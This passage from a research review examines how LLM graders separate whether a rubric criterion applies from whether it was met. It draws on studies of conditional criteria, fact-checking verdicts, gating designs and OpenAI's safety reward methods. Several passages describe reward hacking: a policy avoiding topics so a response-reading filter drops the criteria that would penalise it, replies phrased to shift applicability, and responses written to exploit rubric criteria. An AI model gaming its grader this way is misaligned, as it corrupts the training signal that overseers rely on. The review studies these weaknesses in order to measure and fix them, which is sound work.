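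Training can reduce these mistakes. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,400 examples from the airline industry, using reasoning that GPT-5 had written after seeing the correct labels. In all three industries, including the two it had not trained on, the fine-tuned model got every turn right in more dialogues than GPT-5 did. Its score on compliant turns nearly doubled, which suggests it became much better at choosing guidelines. However, the same program generated the training and test dialogues, so the model may have learned how that program tends to write violations. The researchers did not sort the model's remaining errors by cause.

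### The same requirement in four wordings

In a full rulebook, many guidelines compete to explain each reply. Han and Kim studied the effect of a condition on a single criterion by writing 12 criteria for support counselors in four ways. One criterion, for example, took these forms:

- **Plain:** the counselor asks about the client's situation before first giving advice.
- **Negated:** the counselor does not first give advice without having asked about the situation.
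- **Conditional:** if the client has not asked for advice, the counselor asks about the situation before first giving advice.
- **Exception:** the counselor asks about the situation before first giving advice, unless the client has asked for advice.

The plain and negated wordings mean the same thing, as do the conditional and exception wordings. Six inexpensive models from three companies graded 60 natural support dialogues and 144 short constructed ones, answering "met", "violated" or "not applicable".

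The constructed dialogues are minimal pairs. For each criterion, the counselor's words stay the same while one sentence from the client changes. In that sentence, the client states the exception outright, implies it, denies it or doesn't mention it. Since the counselor's words are fixed, any change in the correct verdict on a conditional criterion must come from the trigger.

The table gives the average kappa between graders from different companies. All the dialogues were in Korean, but the criteria were in either English or Korean.

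| Dialogues | Language of criteria | Plain | Negated | Conditional | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed | English | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Constructed | Korean | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Natural | English | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Natural | Korean | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.70 |

With English criteria, adding a condition lowered kappa by 0.16 on the constructed dialogues but by only 0.03 on the natural ones. The trigger matters much more often in the constructed dialogues. In a quarter of them, the client only implies the exception, so a literal reading and the intended reading lead to different verdicts. GPT-5.4 nano followed the literal reading in 92% of these cases and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 52%. The two models must therefore have disagreed on at least 40% of them, or about 10% of all the constructed cases. The larger drop is better evidence of what happens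 when triggers are hard to read than of how often that happens in ordinary dialogues.

The condition may not be the main cause of the lower agreement. Negated criteria add no trigger, yet graders agreed on them less than on conditional criteria in three of the four rows. Single models also gave different verdicts to the plain and negated wordings, neither of which has a condition, in 12.1% of cases with English criteria and 14.1% with Korean ones. Their verdicts differed between the "if" and "unless" wordings at similar rates, 11.0% in English and 14.9% in Korean. Complicated phrasing seems to cause a good part of the disagreement and inconsistency.

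The comparison is also biased in the other direction, because some of the plain criteria contain triggers. One requires the counselor to recommend checking with a professional in any turn that gives medical or legal information. Another requires a reason whenever the counselor says that things will get better. At least four of the 12 criteria depend on something the counselor may never do. The comparison is therefore partly between criteria with one trigger and criteria with two, which could understate the difficulty that triggers cause.

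Han and Kim also recalculated overall agreement after merging "not applicable" with "met". With English criteria, kappa fell slightly, from 0.745 to 0.722. It would have risen sharply if most disagreements had been between these two verdicts, so many must have involved "violated". Those disagreements change the reward even when "not applicable" earns full credit.

#### Reasons, examples and repeated requests

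Graders agreed more when they had to write a one-sentence reason before the verdict. On matched cases, kappa rose from 0.71 to 0.78 with English criteria and from 0.55 to 0.64 with Korean ones.

Giving the graders one satisfying and one violating example for each criterion also did not reduce the gap between the languages, although it improved agreement on negated criteria in both. None of the examples showed a case in which the criterion did not apply, so the experiment did not test whether examples of absent triggers would help.

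Random variation explains only part of the disagreement. When Han and Kim sent the same request three times, five of the six models agreed with their own answers at a kappa of at least 0.85. GPT-5.4 nano was the least consistent, at 0.74.

All these results measure consistency, not accuracy, because Claude wrote the cases and no person labeled them. Six graders could agree on a wrong reading, and a grader that disagreed with the other five could be right. The mismatched verdicts on reworded pairs do imply a minimum error rate. If a model changes its verdict in 11% to 15% of pairs, its average error rate over the two wordings must be at least half that, about 5.5% to 7.5%. This calculation doesn't distinguish applicability errors from fulfillment errors.

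Stronger models may do much better. Claude Opus 5.5, which the researchers ran only for reference, changed its verdict between the "if" and "unless" wordings in none of the constructed cases with Korean criteria and in 2.2% of those with English criteria. However, it failed to return 9.5% of its verdicts. It also used some reasoning, which the researchers had turned off or minimized for the other models, so the comparison cannot show whether size or reasoning made the difference.

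### Rules that modify other rules

A condition can also change how another rule applies. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,000 conversations and 3,000 safety policies, asking graders to list every rule that a conversation violated. The easiest policies contain rules that graders can judge separately, including some that fit the topic but are not triggered. The next level adds exceptions that can waive a rule and conditions that can make one stricter. The hardest policies have the same structure but use invented concepts.

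GPT-5.5, the best model tested, found exactly the right set of violations in 54.0% of cases at the easiest level, 35.3% at the next and 12.9% at the hardest. The drop between the first two levels is consistent with exceptions and conditions making grading harder.

As with the exact clause lists in the rooftop-solar study, these percentages understate graders' accuracy on individual rules. The policies average about 20 rules, and a grader that judged each of 20 rules correctly 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get the whole set right in 54% of cases. At 95% per rule, it would do so in 36%. A modest increase in errors on each rule could therefore account for the fall from 54.0% to 35.3%. Some of the fall may also come from the extra rules, which give the grader more chances to make a mistake. The exact-set score also does not separate the two kinds of error, because a grader can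 miss a violation by misreading either the trigger or the conversation.

### Removing the condition

Qi and colleagues isolated the trigger more directly, but they tested the policy instead of the grader. In the test described in the opening section, they removed the conditions from constraints the policy had failed. More than 30% of the failures disappeared, and they attributed these to missed conditions.

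The models' overall success rates allow a rough check on this figure. If failed condition checks explain why conditional constraints are harder, correcting them should raise the success rate on conditional constraints close to the rate on plain ones. The last column assumes that exactly 30% of each model's failures on conditional constraints disappear.

| Model | Plain constraints | Conditional constraints | Conditional, with 30% of failures corrected |
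|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 59.8% | 37.5% | 56.3% |
| GPT-4o | 58.0% | 35.1% | 54.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 57.5% | 35.6% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 56.1% | 41.4% | 59.0% |

The correction removes most of the gap for three models and slightly reverses it for DeepSeek-R1. This supports the researchers' explanation, although the plain and conditional constraints also cover different requirements, so they may differ in difficulty for other reasons.

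Removing a condition settles whether the constraint applies, but it also shortens the constraint and turns it into a direct instruction, which may draw the model's attention to it. Some failures might also have disappeared after any change to the wording. A control that reworded the constraint but kept the condition would have shown how many failures disappear from rewording alone. Qi and colleagues do not report such a control, so the 30% may include failures unrelated to the trigger.

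The test can also show only that a model left out a required action, not that it performed an action when the condition was absent, because the benchmark excludes constraints whose conditions do not hold. A model that always performed the action would therefore never fail the condition check. A test of graders with the same limitation would not detect over-application.

### Reluctance to withhold a verdict

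Graders might also judge a trigger correctly and still avoid the verdict that follows from it. The best evidence for this comes from fact-checking. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, gave language models a claim and a set of evidence and asked for one of four verdicts: "supported", "refuted", "conflicting" or "not enough evidence". Only the first two take a side. Human annotators supplied the evidence, so a poor search could not explain a wrong verdict.

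A panel of three models took a side on 28 of 150 claims labeled "conflicting" (18.7%). Four newer models, tested individually, did so on 21% to 48% of them. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but qualified this for patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. The panel answered "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96.

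The models made the same kind of mistake when evidence was missing as when it conflicted. On 35 claims labeled "not enough evidence", the panel took a side in 17% of cases and the single models in 9% to 29%.

These rates came from a prompt that strongly encouraged the "conflicting" verdict. The prompt explained when to use that verdict, told the models not to reduce mixed evidence to one side, and gave three worked examples that all ended in "conflicting". When Xu replaced it with a short, neutral description of the four labels, all four newer models took a side on 59% to 64% of the conflicting claims. On one-sided evidence, the models used "conflicting" less often with the detailed prompt than with the neutral one, so the detailed prompt had not simply made them call everything conflicting.

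#### Recognizing a conflict without reporting it

In a new conversation that did not mention a verdict, Xu asked the models whether the evidence both supported and refuted the claim. GPT-5.6 Terra recognized the conflict in 29 of the 44 cases where it had taken a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45. When the evidence was one-sided and they had judged it correctly, they reported a conflict in only 8% and 12% of cases, respectively. The question was too unreliable with the other two models to support a conclusion.

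A model that recognizes a conflict when asked about it may not have noticed the conflict while choosing its verdict. In a further test, each model therefore listed the evidence for and against the claim, then gave a verdict with the list in view. In two-thirds of the cases where GPT-5.6 Terra still took a side, its list included evidence for the other side.

Making the list reduced GPT-5.6 Terra's rate of taking a side on conflicting claims from 29% to 18%, correcting 17 verdicts. But it also raised the model's rate of wrongly reporting a conflict in one-sided evidence from 9% to 20%, adding 11 errors. The list also helped Claude Sonnet 5 and gpt-oss-120b, with little or no rise in false conflicts, but it did not help Mistral Small 4.

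A panel does not necessarily correct the problem. In 13 of 27 cases where the panel wrongly took a side, one model had declined to do so and the other two outvoted it.

#### How far the analogy goes

Like N/A, the verdicts "conflicting" and "not enough evidence" require the grader to decline to choose between two more definite answers. If graders are similarly reluctant to use N/A, they will over-apply criteria, returning "met" or "violated" on ones that do not apply. However, "conflicting" does not mean "not applicable", and "not enough evidence" is closer to "cannot assess".

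This reluctance is not universal. In the accounting study, GPT-4.1 almost never used N/A, but Gemini 2.5 Pro used it on many rules that did apply. The reference labels in the fact-checking study are uncertain. In a trial round, two people reviewed 20 claims and agreed on 15 about whether the verdict should preserve a conflict, but they never both chose to preserve it, and kappa was −0.14. Xu did not complete the full human review and reports error rates relative to the dataset's labels, so some of the verdicts counted as errors may be defensible.

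### What the experiments isolate

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) helps show which manipulations can separate the two errors. The study kept a health conversation and criterion fixed and replaced a satisfying response with a violating one. The grader, Qwen2.5-7B, reversed its verdict as expected in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. Reversing the criterion while keeping the response changed the verdict in 16.8% of cases for one model's responses and 32.2% for another's. Qwen2.5-7B is small and fairly old, so these rates are weak evidence about current graders.

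Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verdict Without the Rule*, instead changed the rule in compliance cases. Deleting the rule changed only 5.3% of verdicts on average across five models. The accuracy of the four general-purpose models stayed nearly the same, which suggests that they could decide most of the cases from the facts alone. High accuracy on such cases cannot show that a grader reads triggers well, because the grader may not need the rule.

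| What changes | What stays fixed | What a wrong verdict can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's reply (Yang and colleagues) | The rulebook given to the grader | Either error |
| One client sentence (Han and Kim) | The criterion and the counselor's words | An applicability error on conditional criteria |
| The criterion's wording (Han and Kim) | The dialogue and the criterion's meaning | Inconsistent reading, which can cause either error |
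| The condition in an instruction (Qi and colleagues) | The rest of the instruction | The policy's failure to notice a trigger |
| The response (Bagaria and colleagues) | The conversation and the criterion | A fulfillment error, if the criterion applies |
| The rule (Sadhu and colleagues) | The facts of the case | Whether the verdict depends on the rule |

An unchanged verdict can be correct. If a criterion about minors does not apply to a 34-year-old, the verdict should stay N/A when either the reply's behavior or the criterion's demand is reversed. A test that scored every unchanged verdict as an error would penalize a grader for judging applicability correctly.

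The minimal pairs come closest to isolating applicability, but Han and Kim used them to compare graders with each other and did not score whether each verdict changed as it should. They also kept the counselor's words fixed within each criterion. None of these experiments both varied the trigger and the response separately in the same set of cases and scored the graders against known answers, which would be the most direct way to compare the two error rates.

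The results differ most clearly on how much triggers matter. Choosing the wrong guideline caused most of GPT-5's missed violations in the service dialogues, yet adding a condition barely lowered agreement in the natural support dialogues. The number of competing rules may explain the difference. GPT-5 had to pick one guideline from a rulebook in which several steps could resemble the same reply, while the six inexpensive models were given the criterion to grade. Conditions mattered more in the constructed dialogues, where the client sometimes only implied the deciding fact. Similar rules and unclear facts may therefore cause more applicability errors than the presence of an "if", but no experiment varied the number of rules while keeping the dialogues and triggers the same.

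The experiments also give mixed evidence on whether explanations help. Writing a reason raised agreement among the inexpensive graders, and listing evidence reduced some errors in fact-checking. But in two examples from the opening section, GPT-5's verdict on the crisis-line reply and Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict on the counselor's summary were wrong even though each explanation described the conversation accurately. A developer who checked only whether the explanations described the conversation accurately would have missed both errors.

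## Graders that decide applicability first

If a grader makes errors because it weighs the trigger and the requirement together, one remedy is to ask about the trigger separately. A two-step grader starts with a call, the gate, that decides whether the criterion applies. If the gate's answer is yes, a fulfillment call judges whether the response met the criterion. The alternative is a single call that chooses among "met", "violated" and "not applicable", as in the accounting study.

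For the criterion about parents, the gate checks only whether the user said they are under 18, and the fulfillment call then checks only whether the reply suggested involving a parent. The accounting study's prompt didn't specify which question to answer first, which may partly explain GPT-4.1's over-application.

### What the fulfillment call cannot repair

If the gate misses "I'm 15" and returns N/A, the fulfillment call never runs, so the grader cannot detect the missing suggestion, however accurate that call is. If the gate instead treats a daughter's age as the user's, the fulfillment call receives a criterion that does not apply. When the fulfillment call can answer only "met" or "violated", both answers are wrong, and the whole grader's over-application and under-application rates equal the gate's.

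Letting the fulfillment call also return N/A gives it a chance to correct over-application. Let o₁ and u₁ be the gate's error rates. Let o₂ be the share of wrongly admitted criteria that the fulfillment call fails to catch, and u₂ the share of rightly admitted criteria that it wrongly marks N/A. The grader's rates become

o = o₁ · o₂

u = u₁ + (1 − u₁)u₂

If the gate errs 15% of the time in each direction, o₂ is 0.4 and u₂ is 0.05, over-application falls from 15% to 6% and under-application rises from 15% to 19%. The gate should admit doubtful cases, because the fulfillment call can still reject them but cannot recover cases the gate has rejected. If the same model reads the same conversation in both calls, it may well repeat its mistake, which would put o₂ close to 1 and remove most of the reduction in over-application.

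The gate also restricts measurements of fulfillment to the cases it admits, which may be easier than the rest. Similarly, nurses' agreement on care could be measured only where both nurses considered the indicator applicable.

### A gate that requires evidence

*FLOW-A11Y* (Fliti, Kokorina and colleagues, 2026) describes a grader that uses no language model to decide which criteria apply. It checks websites against 45 of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, an international standard for making sites usable by people with disabilities. These 45 concern behavior that appears only when someone uses the site, so an AI agent carries out a task in a real browser, such as searching for a park and moving through the results by keyboard, while the program records keystrokes, changes of focus and updates to the page.

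For each guideline, the gate checks the recording for the required evidence. If the relevant interaction never occurred, the gate returns "incomplete", which corresponds to "cannot assess". A guideline about keyboard focus gets this verdict if the agent never pressed a key. If the recording shows that the guideline has nothing to apply to, for example because no page contained audio or video, the gate returns N/A. Gemini judges the remaining cases and must cite evidence from the recording for any failure or warning.

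The researchers hand-labeled 765 combinations of task and guideline as pass, fail, warning or N/A. The table groups the first three as "applies".

| Human label | Pass, fail or warning | N/A | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies (248) | 141 | 40 | 67 |
| N/A (517) | 28 | 252 | 237 |

The system over-applied guidelines in 5% of the N/A cases and under-applied them in 16% of the cases where they applied. The over-application rate was low partly because the system returned "incomplete" on 237 of the N/A cases. The labelers could examine the live website as well as the recording, so they could sometimes rule out a guideline when the recording alone was not enough to do so.

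Of the 252 correct N/A verdicts, 170 were easy because they were on audio and video guidelines, which applied to none of the tasks. On all other guidelines, the system recognized 82 of 347 N/A cases, or 24%.

Scoring only the cases that received a definite verdict can inflate a fulfillment score. In these data, 97 of the 141 definite verdicts on applicable cases were correct (69%), but those 97 make up only 39% of all 248 applicable cases.

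Fliti and colleagues also report results from an earlier version, which called the model 609 times for 630 cases. The final version made 203 calls for 765 cases. The share of reported failures that were real rose from 23.5% to 41.4%, while the share of real failures the system found fell from 72.7% to 38.7%. A stricter gate would produce this pattern, but the versions differed in several other ways and completed different sets of tasks. The final test also had only 31 real failures. The system marked none of them N/A, although it returned "incomplete" on six.

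### Google's relevance filter

A gate can serve some purposes even if it is much less accurate than its designers would like. *A scalable framework for evaluating health language models* (Metwally and McDuff, 2025) describes one that Google Research used to shorten a long rubric. The team had replaced rating scales for health answers with a larger number of yes-or-no questions. Raters agreed more on these, but answering them all took people too long. Gemini 1.5 Pro therefore read the user's query, the response and one criterion at a time, and decided whether the criterion was relevant.

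The filter had an average accuracy of 0.77 and an F1 score of 0.83 when compared with the majority view of three medical experts. F1 combines the share of relevant criteria that the filter kept with the share of kept criteria that were relevant. These figures imply that about 56% of all decisions correctly kept a criterion, 21% correctly removed one, and 23% were wrong. The split between over-application and under-application errors makes a large difference, but these figures are not enough to calculate it.

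| How the errors divide | Criteria truly relevant | Over-application rate | Under-application rate | F1 if every criterion were kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All over-application | 56% | 52% | 0% | 0.72 |
| Half of each | 68% | 36% | 17% | 0.81 |
| All under-application | 79% | 0% | 29% | 0.88 |

These rates are approximate because the published figures are averages. If the errors divided evenly, the filter kept more than a third of the irrelevant criteria, and keeping every criterion would have given almost as high an F1 score.

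Despite these errors, rubrics shortened by Gemini improved agreement between raters as much as rubrics shortened using the experts' labels. Average scores from the two versions also followed similar trends as the researchers added more of the user's health data to the query. Shortening the rubrics cut evaluation time by more than half, making them faster to complete than the original rating scales. Metwally and McDuff conclude that an imperfect filter still captures the essential signal.

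#### Average scores and individual rewards

That conclusion fits the uses they tested, but neither result is much evidence about errors in individual cases. Agreement between raters is a weak test of a filter because all the raters can answer the same wrongly chosen questions. They might agree easily on an irrelevant question, since the response clearly does not do what the question asks about.

Average scores stay accurate for a different reason, which is that errors in individual scores largely cancel out. Suppose the filter keeps ten criteria for each response, but two are wrongly included in place of two that should have been kept. If responses pass each criterion 70% of the time, independently, this substitution typically moves one response's score by about 0.09, but the average of 100 responses by only about 0.01. The errors would therefore almost never reverse a true difference of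 0.05 between two groups of 100 responses, but they would reverse the same difference between two single responses about a third of the time.

GRPO compares single responses, so averaging does not protect it in this way. If the filter's errors divide evenly, the false incentive (1 − p)o is about 0.12, and more training data would not reduce it. An average score can rise steadily with answer quality while the reward still encourages needless additions.

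#### A filter that reads the response

Google's filter read the response as well as the query, so a response could affect which criteria it was graded on. Suppose a user asks about a diabetes drug and the answer never mentions side effects. The filter might classify a criterion about side effects as irrelevant and remove it. The answer then loses no points for the omission, while a more thorough answer is graded on how well it covers side effects. In training, a policy could raise its score by avoiding subjects it handles badly.

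One of the Google experiments came close to testing this. For 141 people with metabolic conditions, the researchers produced one set of answers using the person's full health data and another with key measurements withheld. An automated grader using the yes-or-no questions consistently scored the second set lower. But the researchers describe using the full rubric here, without the filter, so the experiment doesn't show whether the filter would have kept the criteria that exposed the missing information.

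### Gates that read only the prompt

*PReMISE* avoids this risk by judging applicability from the prompt alone. DeepSeek-V3 reads a criterion and a prompt and answers yes or no to whether the criterion applies. *PReMISE* used these answers to compare reusable rubrics by the average share of their criteria that applied to a prompt. It did not use them to filter criteria during grading.

On one dataset of general requests, AgentEval's four broad criteria, such as helpfulness and clarity, applied to a prompt 82% of the time. The 20 criteria that *PReMISE* derived from human preferences applied 58% of the time, so about 11 or 12 applied to a typical prompt. Criteria from another method, Auto-Rubric, applied 3% of the time. At that rate, a gate that admitted 5% of inapplicable criteria would let through more inapplicable criteria than applicable ones. The researchers checked another of their model-based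 judgments against people but report no such check for applicability, so these percentages depend on DeepSeek-V3's judgments of which criteria apply.

#### Adding a condition to a criterion

*PReMISE* can also repair a criterion by adding a condition. In one example, "Response provides complete executable code" is rewritten so that the score is 0 if the prompt does not request code and otherwise depends on the code. This gives N/A cases zero credit, which lowers the average score of any system that receives many prompts without code.

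The condition is one of seven kinds of edit. Another tells the grader not to reward superficial features, and another caps the score when a response has a serious flaw. To test the edits, one model wrote responses designed to score well while violating the intent of a criterion. These attacks counted as successful if the grader gave the response at least 7 out of 10 and a separate model confirmed that it was an exploit. Refinement as a whole cut successful attacks from 46.4% to 36.0%. Agreement between graders fell only slightly, from 0.531 to 0.519 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance.

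The appendix does not isolate the effect of applicability conditions. The search procedure measures each edit alone before trying combinations, but the published results cover only the final rubrics. The conditions may not have narrowed the criteria much, since the average share of applicable criteria was 57.7% both before and after this refinement on the dataset where the researchers checked. This evidence is weak because the refined rubric also had fewer criteria and the answers to the applicability question may not reflect an added condition.

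The measured attack rate could fall without the grader getting better at detecting exploits on prompts where the criterion applies, because a condition that assigns 0 to every response on prompts outside its scope makes a successful attack impossible on those prompts.

### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

OpenAI used a version of applicability-first grading in safety training. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) first assigned each request a type of response. A "hard refusal" called for a short apology and a statement that the model could not help. A "soft refusal" called for a more empathetic reply, for example to someone considering self-harm, and "comply" called for a full answer. A grader then estimated whether simple statements about the model's response were true, such as "contains an apology" or "is judgmental", and each type had its own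 rules for how those statements affected the reward.

The choice of type mattered more than an ordinary gate because the same behavior could be right under one type's rules and wrong under another's. If the system labeled a harmless request "hard refusal", it rewarded the policy for refusing and penalized it for helping, and a more accurate grader would only have done so more reliably.

Automatic labels matched human labels on 85% of the requests labeled "comply", 90% of those labeled "hard refusal" and 96% of those labeled "soft refusal". Weighted by the number of training prompts of each type, the disagreement rate is about 12%, though some of these disagreements may be human mistakes. The largest grader judged 93.6% of the individual statements correctly, on a hand-labeled set that the researchers also used to refine its instructions. Its 6.4% error rate is not directly comparable to the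 12% disagreement rate, since each reward depended on several statements.

Training nevertheless worked well. In a human evaluation, 97.3% of the trained model's responses contained no disallowed content, and the model avoided needless refusals on 97.0% of harmless requests. For a model trained on human safety ratings, the figures were 100% and 84.7%. Random mislabeling, like wrongly chosen "else" branches, weakens the right incentive without reversing it. If the rules for two types were exact opposites, a 12% mislabeling rate would leave 76% of the advantage of following the correct type.

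#### From choosing a type to scoring the answer

OpenAI later moved away from deciding in advance whether to comply or refuse. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe the approach used for GPT-5. They found that training centered on the request made a model sensitive to how the request was worded. For example, OpenAI's earlier model o3 fully answered a technically phrased question about igniting pyrotechnics but refused a blunter request for the same information.

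In the newer method, one reward model scores how safe the response is and another scores how helpful it is, both from 0 to 1. The reward is the product:

r = h · s

An unsafe answer with s = 0 gets no reward, however helpful it is, and a borderline answer with s = 0.5 gets half its helpfulness score. Because the safety score can take intermediate values, a small error in it causes only a small error in the reward. The method still depends partly on deciding applicability, because each prompt's safety category, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing, determines which safety specification applies. A wrong category could lead the reward model to judge the answer by the wrong standard.

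Yuan and colleagues compared this method with refusal training on otherwise matched models. The new method improved safety on ambiguous requests, which could serve harmless or harmful purposes, and kept it about the same on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. They measured helpfulness only on responses graded safe. For malicious requests, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale, and the similar safety rates suggest that excluding unsafe responses explains little of the gain. The helpfulness comparison is harder to interpret for ambiguous requests, because the new method answered more of them safely and its average includes those additional answers.

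### When a single call is better

None of these studies compared a two-step grader with a single three-verdict call on the same cases, so the choice depends partly on cost and on the kind of trigger. A fine-tuned grader can also decide applicability and fulfillment in one call, as Yang and colleagues' did by choosing the governing guideline and judging the reply together.

Whether two steps take more model calls than one depends on what the gate reads. In the running example, the gate admits 29% of cases. If training generates eight responses to each prompt, a single-call grader needs eight calls per criterion. A gate that reads each response also needs eight calls, plus an average of 2.3 fulfillment calls, for a total of 10.3. A gate that reads only the prompt runs once and applies its answer to all eight responses, which brings the total to 3.3. The savings from the prompt-only gate shrink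 as more criteria apply, and it takes more calls than the single-call grader once it admits over 87.5% of cases.

Some triggers, such as the length of the answer, depend on the response, so both the gate and the fulfillment call have to read it. Separating the two steps can also lose useful context when the trigger and the requirement depend on the same passage. For example, a criterion might say "if the reply recommends a medicine, it must warn about that medicine's main risks". The grader has to identify the medicine to decide whether the criterion applies, and a gate that returns only "yes" doesn't pass that information to the fulfillment call, which needs it to judge the warning.

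A rubric can use both designs. A gate can determine facts about the user, such as age, once per prompt, and single calls with an N/A option can handle criteria that depend on what the response contains. Determining the user's age once per prompt also prevents a reply that begins "As an adult" from changing which age-related criteria apply.

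## Measuring the two errors separately

A test that separates the two errors needs cases with and without the trigger, separate human labels for the trigger and the response, and a grader that can answer "not applicable". It should measure errors separately for each criterion, because they can concentrate in a few criteria. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 graded constructed science answers against checklists, and five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors.

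### Choosing the cases

Estimating the natural applicability rate p requires a random sample of real conversations. If people read 500 conversations and find that the user is a minor in 25, p is about 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.4% to 7.3%.

Twenty-five applicable cases are too few to measure errors on, so the researcher has to look for more. A search for phrases like "I'm 15" will mostly find easy cases and make the grader look better than it is. Searching with the grader being tested is worse, because the search will miss the same minors the grader misses, and the measured under-application rate will be close to zero. A broad search for any mention of school, parents or age, followed by human labeling, avoids most of this problem. The 25 cases from the random sample then provide a rough check on whether the search found easier cases than usual.

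The non-applicable cases should include both ordinary adult users and near misses, such as the 34-year-old asking on behalf of a daughter. Near misses are harder, so the researcher should record how often each kind occurs naturally and weight the results by those frequencies. Borderline cases, such as the user with tenth-grade homework, form a separate group.

### Labeling the trigger before the response

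People should label applicability from the conversation alone, before they see the response. Otherwise a response that suggests bringing a parent may lead them to assume the user is young. If the trigger depends on the response, as in "if the output exceeds 100 words", they have to see it, but the researcher can still hide the required action from them.

The raters then judge whether the response performed the required action in every case, including those where the criterion doesn't apply. The labels from those cases measure how often the policy performs the action without the trigger, which is the quantity b in the reward model. Judging every case also provides a fulfillment label for cases where the raters disagreed about the trigger.

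Finally, the grader reads the conversation, response and criterion, then answers "met", "violated" or "not applicable". It should have "cannot assess" as a separate option, and the researcher should report how often the grader chooses it.

### Four rates from one table

Suppose a researcher tests the criterion about parents on 400 invented cases whose applicability nobody disputes.

| Human label | Graded "met" | Graded "violated" | Graded "N/A" | Total |
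|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met | 81 | 9 | 10 | 100 |
| Violated | 16 | 64 | 20 | 100 |
| N/A | 10 | 20 | 170 | 200 |

Each error rate has its own denominator.

| Rate | Errors | Divided by | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-application o | N/A cases graded "met" or "violated" | All N/A cases | 30/200 = 15% | 11–21% |
| Under-application u | Applicable cases graded "N/A" | All applicable cases | 30/200 = 15% | 11–21% |
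| False pass f₁ | Violations graded "met" | Violations graded "met" or "violated" | 16/80 = 20% | 13–30% |
| False fail f₂ | Met cases graded "violated" | Met cases graded "met" or "violated" | 9/90 = 10% | 5–18% |

The denominators for the two fulfillment errors exclude cases the grader marked N/A, because it gave no fulfillment verdict on them. If the researcher divided the false passes by all 100 violations, the false-pass rate would fall to 16%, and a grader could appear to improve at judging fulfillment just by missing more triggers.

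The table also shows that the grader marked 20% of the violations N/A but only 10% of the met cases, a difference that the overall rates hide. If a larger sample confirmed it, that would suggest that the grader is using the reply as evidence of the user's age, and a policy could learn to exploit this.

### Reweighting to natural conditions

Half of these cases are applicable, compared with 5% of real conversations. To estimate how the grader performs in practice, the researcher multiplies the natural share of each human label by the distribution of verdicts in its row:

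natural share of a cell = natural share of the row × (count in the cell / total in the row)

Suppose that the policy complies in 80% of applicable cases. Of 10,000 real conversations, 400 would then be met, 100 violated and 9,500 N/A.

| Human label | Graded "met" | Graded "violated" | Graded "N/A" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met | 324 | 36 | 40 | 400 |
| Violated | 16 | 64 | 20 | 100 |
| N/A | 475 | 950 | 8,075 | 9,500 |

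The over-application rate is still 15%, but the under-application rate falls to 12% because the grader misses fewer triggers on met cases, which are now more common than violations. The share of "violated" verdicts that are real violations falls much more, from 69% (64 of 93) in the balanced sample to 6% (64 of 1,050) in natural conditions.

Applicability errors make up 71% of errors in the balanced sample and 97% after reweighting. Reweighting also raises accuracy from 79% to 85%, although a program that always answered N/A would reach 95%. These figures mean little unless the researcher also reports the mix of cases in the sample.

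### How many cases a rare trigger requires

Medical researchers face the same problem when they test a diagnostic method for a rare disease. *Training of Field-Workers for Rapid Assessment of Scabies Prevalence* uses a method by Buderer that first calculates how many people with the disease a study needs and then divides by the prevalence. For an expected error rate e and a margin of error W, this becomes

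cases needed = 1.96² · e(1 − e) / W²

conversations to read = cases needed / natural share of such cases

To measure an under-application rate of 15% to within 5 percentage points, the researcher needs 196 applicable cases. Finding them by random sampling would take 3,920 conversations if the trigger occurs in 5% of conversations, and 19,600 if it occurs in 1%. Measuring over-application with the same precision takes only 196 N/A cases, which are easy to find.

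The formula is an approximation and tends to give slightly low numbers. For an error rate of 10% and the same margin, it gives 139 cases. Bujang (2023) uses an exact method in *An Elaboration on Sample Size Planning* and calculates that 395 people are needed at a prevalence of 40%, including 158 with the disease. *G6PD testing in support of treatment and elimination of malaria* also gives 158, which means testing 1,580 people at a prevalence of 10%.

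The false-pass rate is the hardest of the four to measure because it requires violations of a criterion that rarely applies. If the expected rate is 20%, the researcher needs 246 violations where the grader treats the criterion as applicable, or 308 in total if the grader marks a fifth of the violations N/A. In the running example, violations occur in 1% of conversations, so a random sample would need 30,800 conversations. Researchers can avoid collecting such a large sample by writing violations themselves.

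Confirming that the over-application rate is very low also takes many N/A cases. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.5%, the target in the earlier example with p = 5%, the researcher would have to test about 600 N/A cases and find no errors.

High precision is not always worth the effort. Bujang calculates that, at a prevalence of 5%, measuring a sensitivity of 70% to within 2.5 points would take 26,580 people, and recommends a study that large only when there is good reason to expect a very accurate test. Similarly, if a grader misses 20 of the first 50 triggers in a pilot, the researcher should fix the grader before measuring its error rate more precisely.

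These sample sizes assume that errors are independent, but they often aren't. In Zhu's study every checklist line applied, so all the errors were fulfillment errors. The grader passed 10.4% of the absent elements and failed 0.1% of the present ones. If the roughly 820 verdicts on absent elements had been independent, the interval around 10.4% would have run from about 8% to 13%. Because errors clustered by question, the actual interval was 5.5% to 15.5%, more than twice as wide. Adding conversations therefore narrows the interval more than adding responses to the same conversation.

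### What a single score hides

Many studies convert N/A into another verdict or drop it, then report a single accuracy or kappa instead of a table of all nine outcomes. The next table applies these methods to the 400 balanced cases.

| Treatment of N/A | Cases scored | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep as a third verdict | 400 | 79% | 0.66 |
| Count as "met" | 400 | 84% | 0.56 |
| Count as "not met" | 400 | 89% | 0.71 |
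| Drop if either side says N/A | 170 | 85% | 0.70 |

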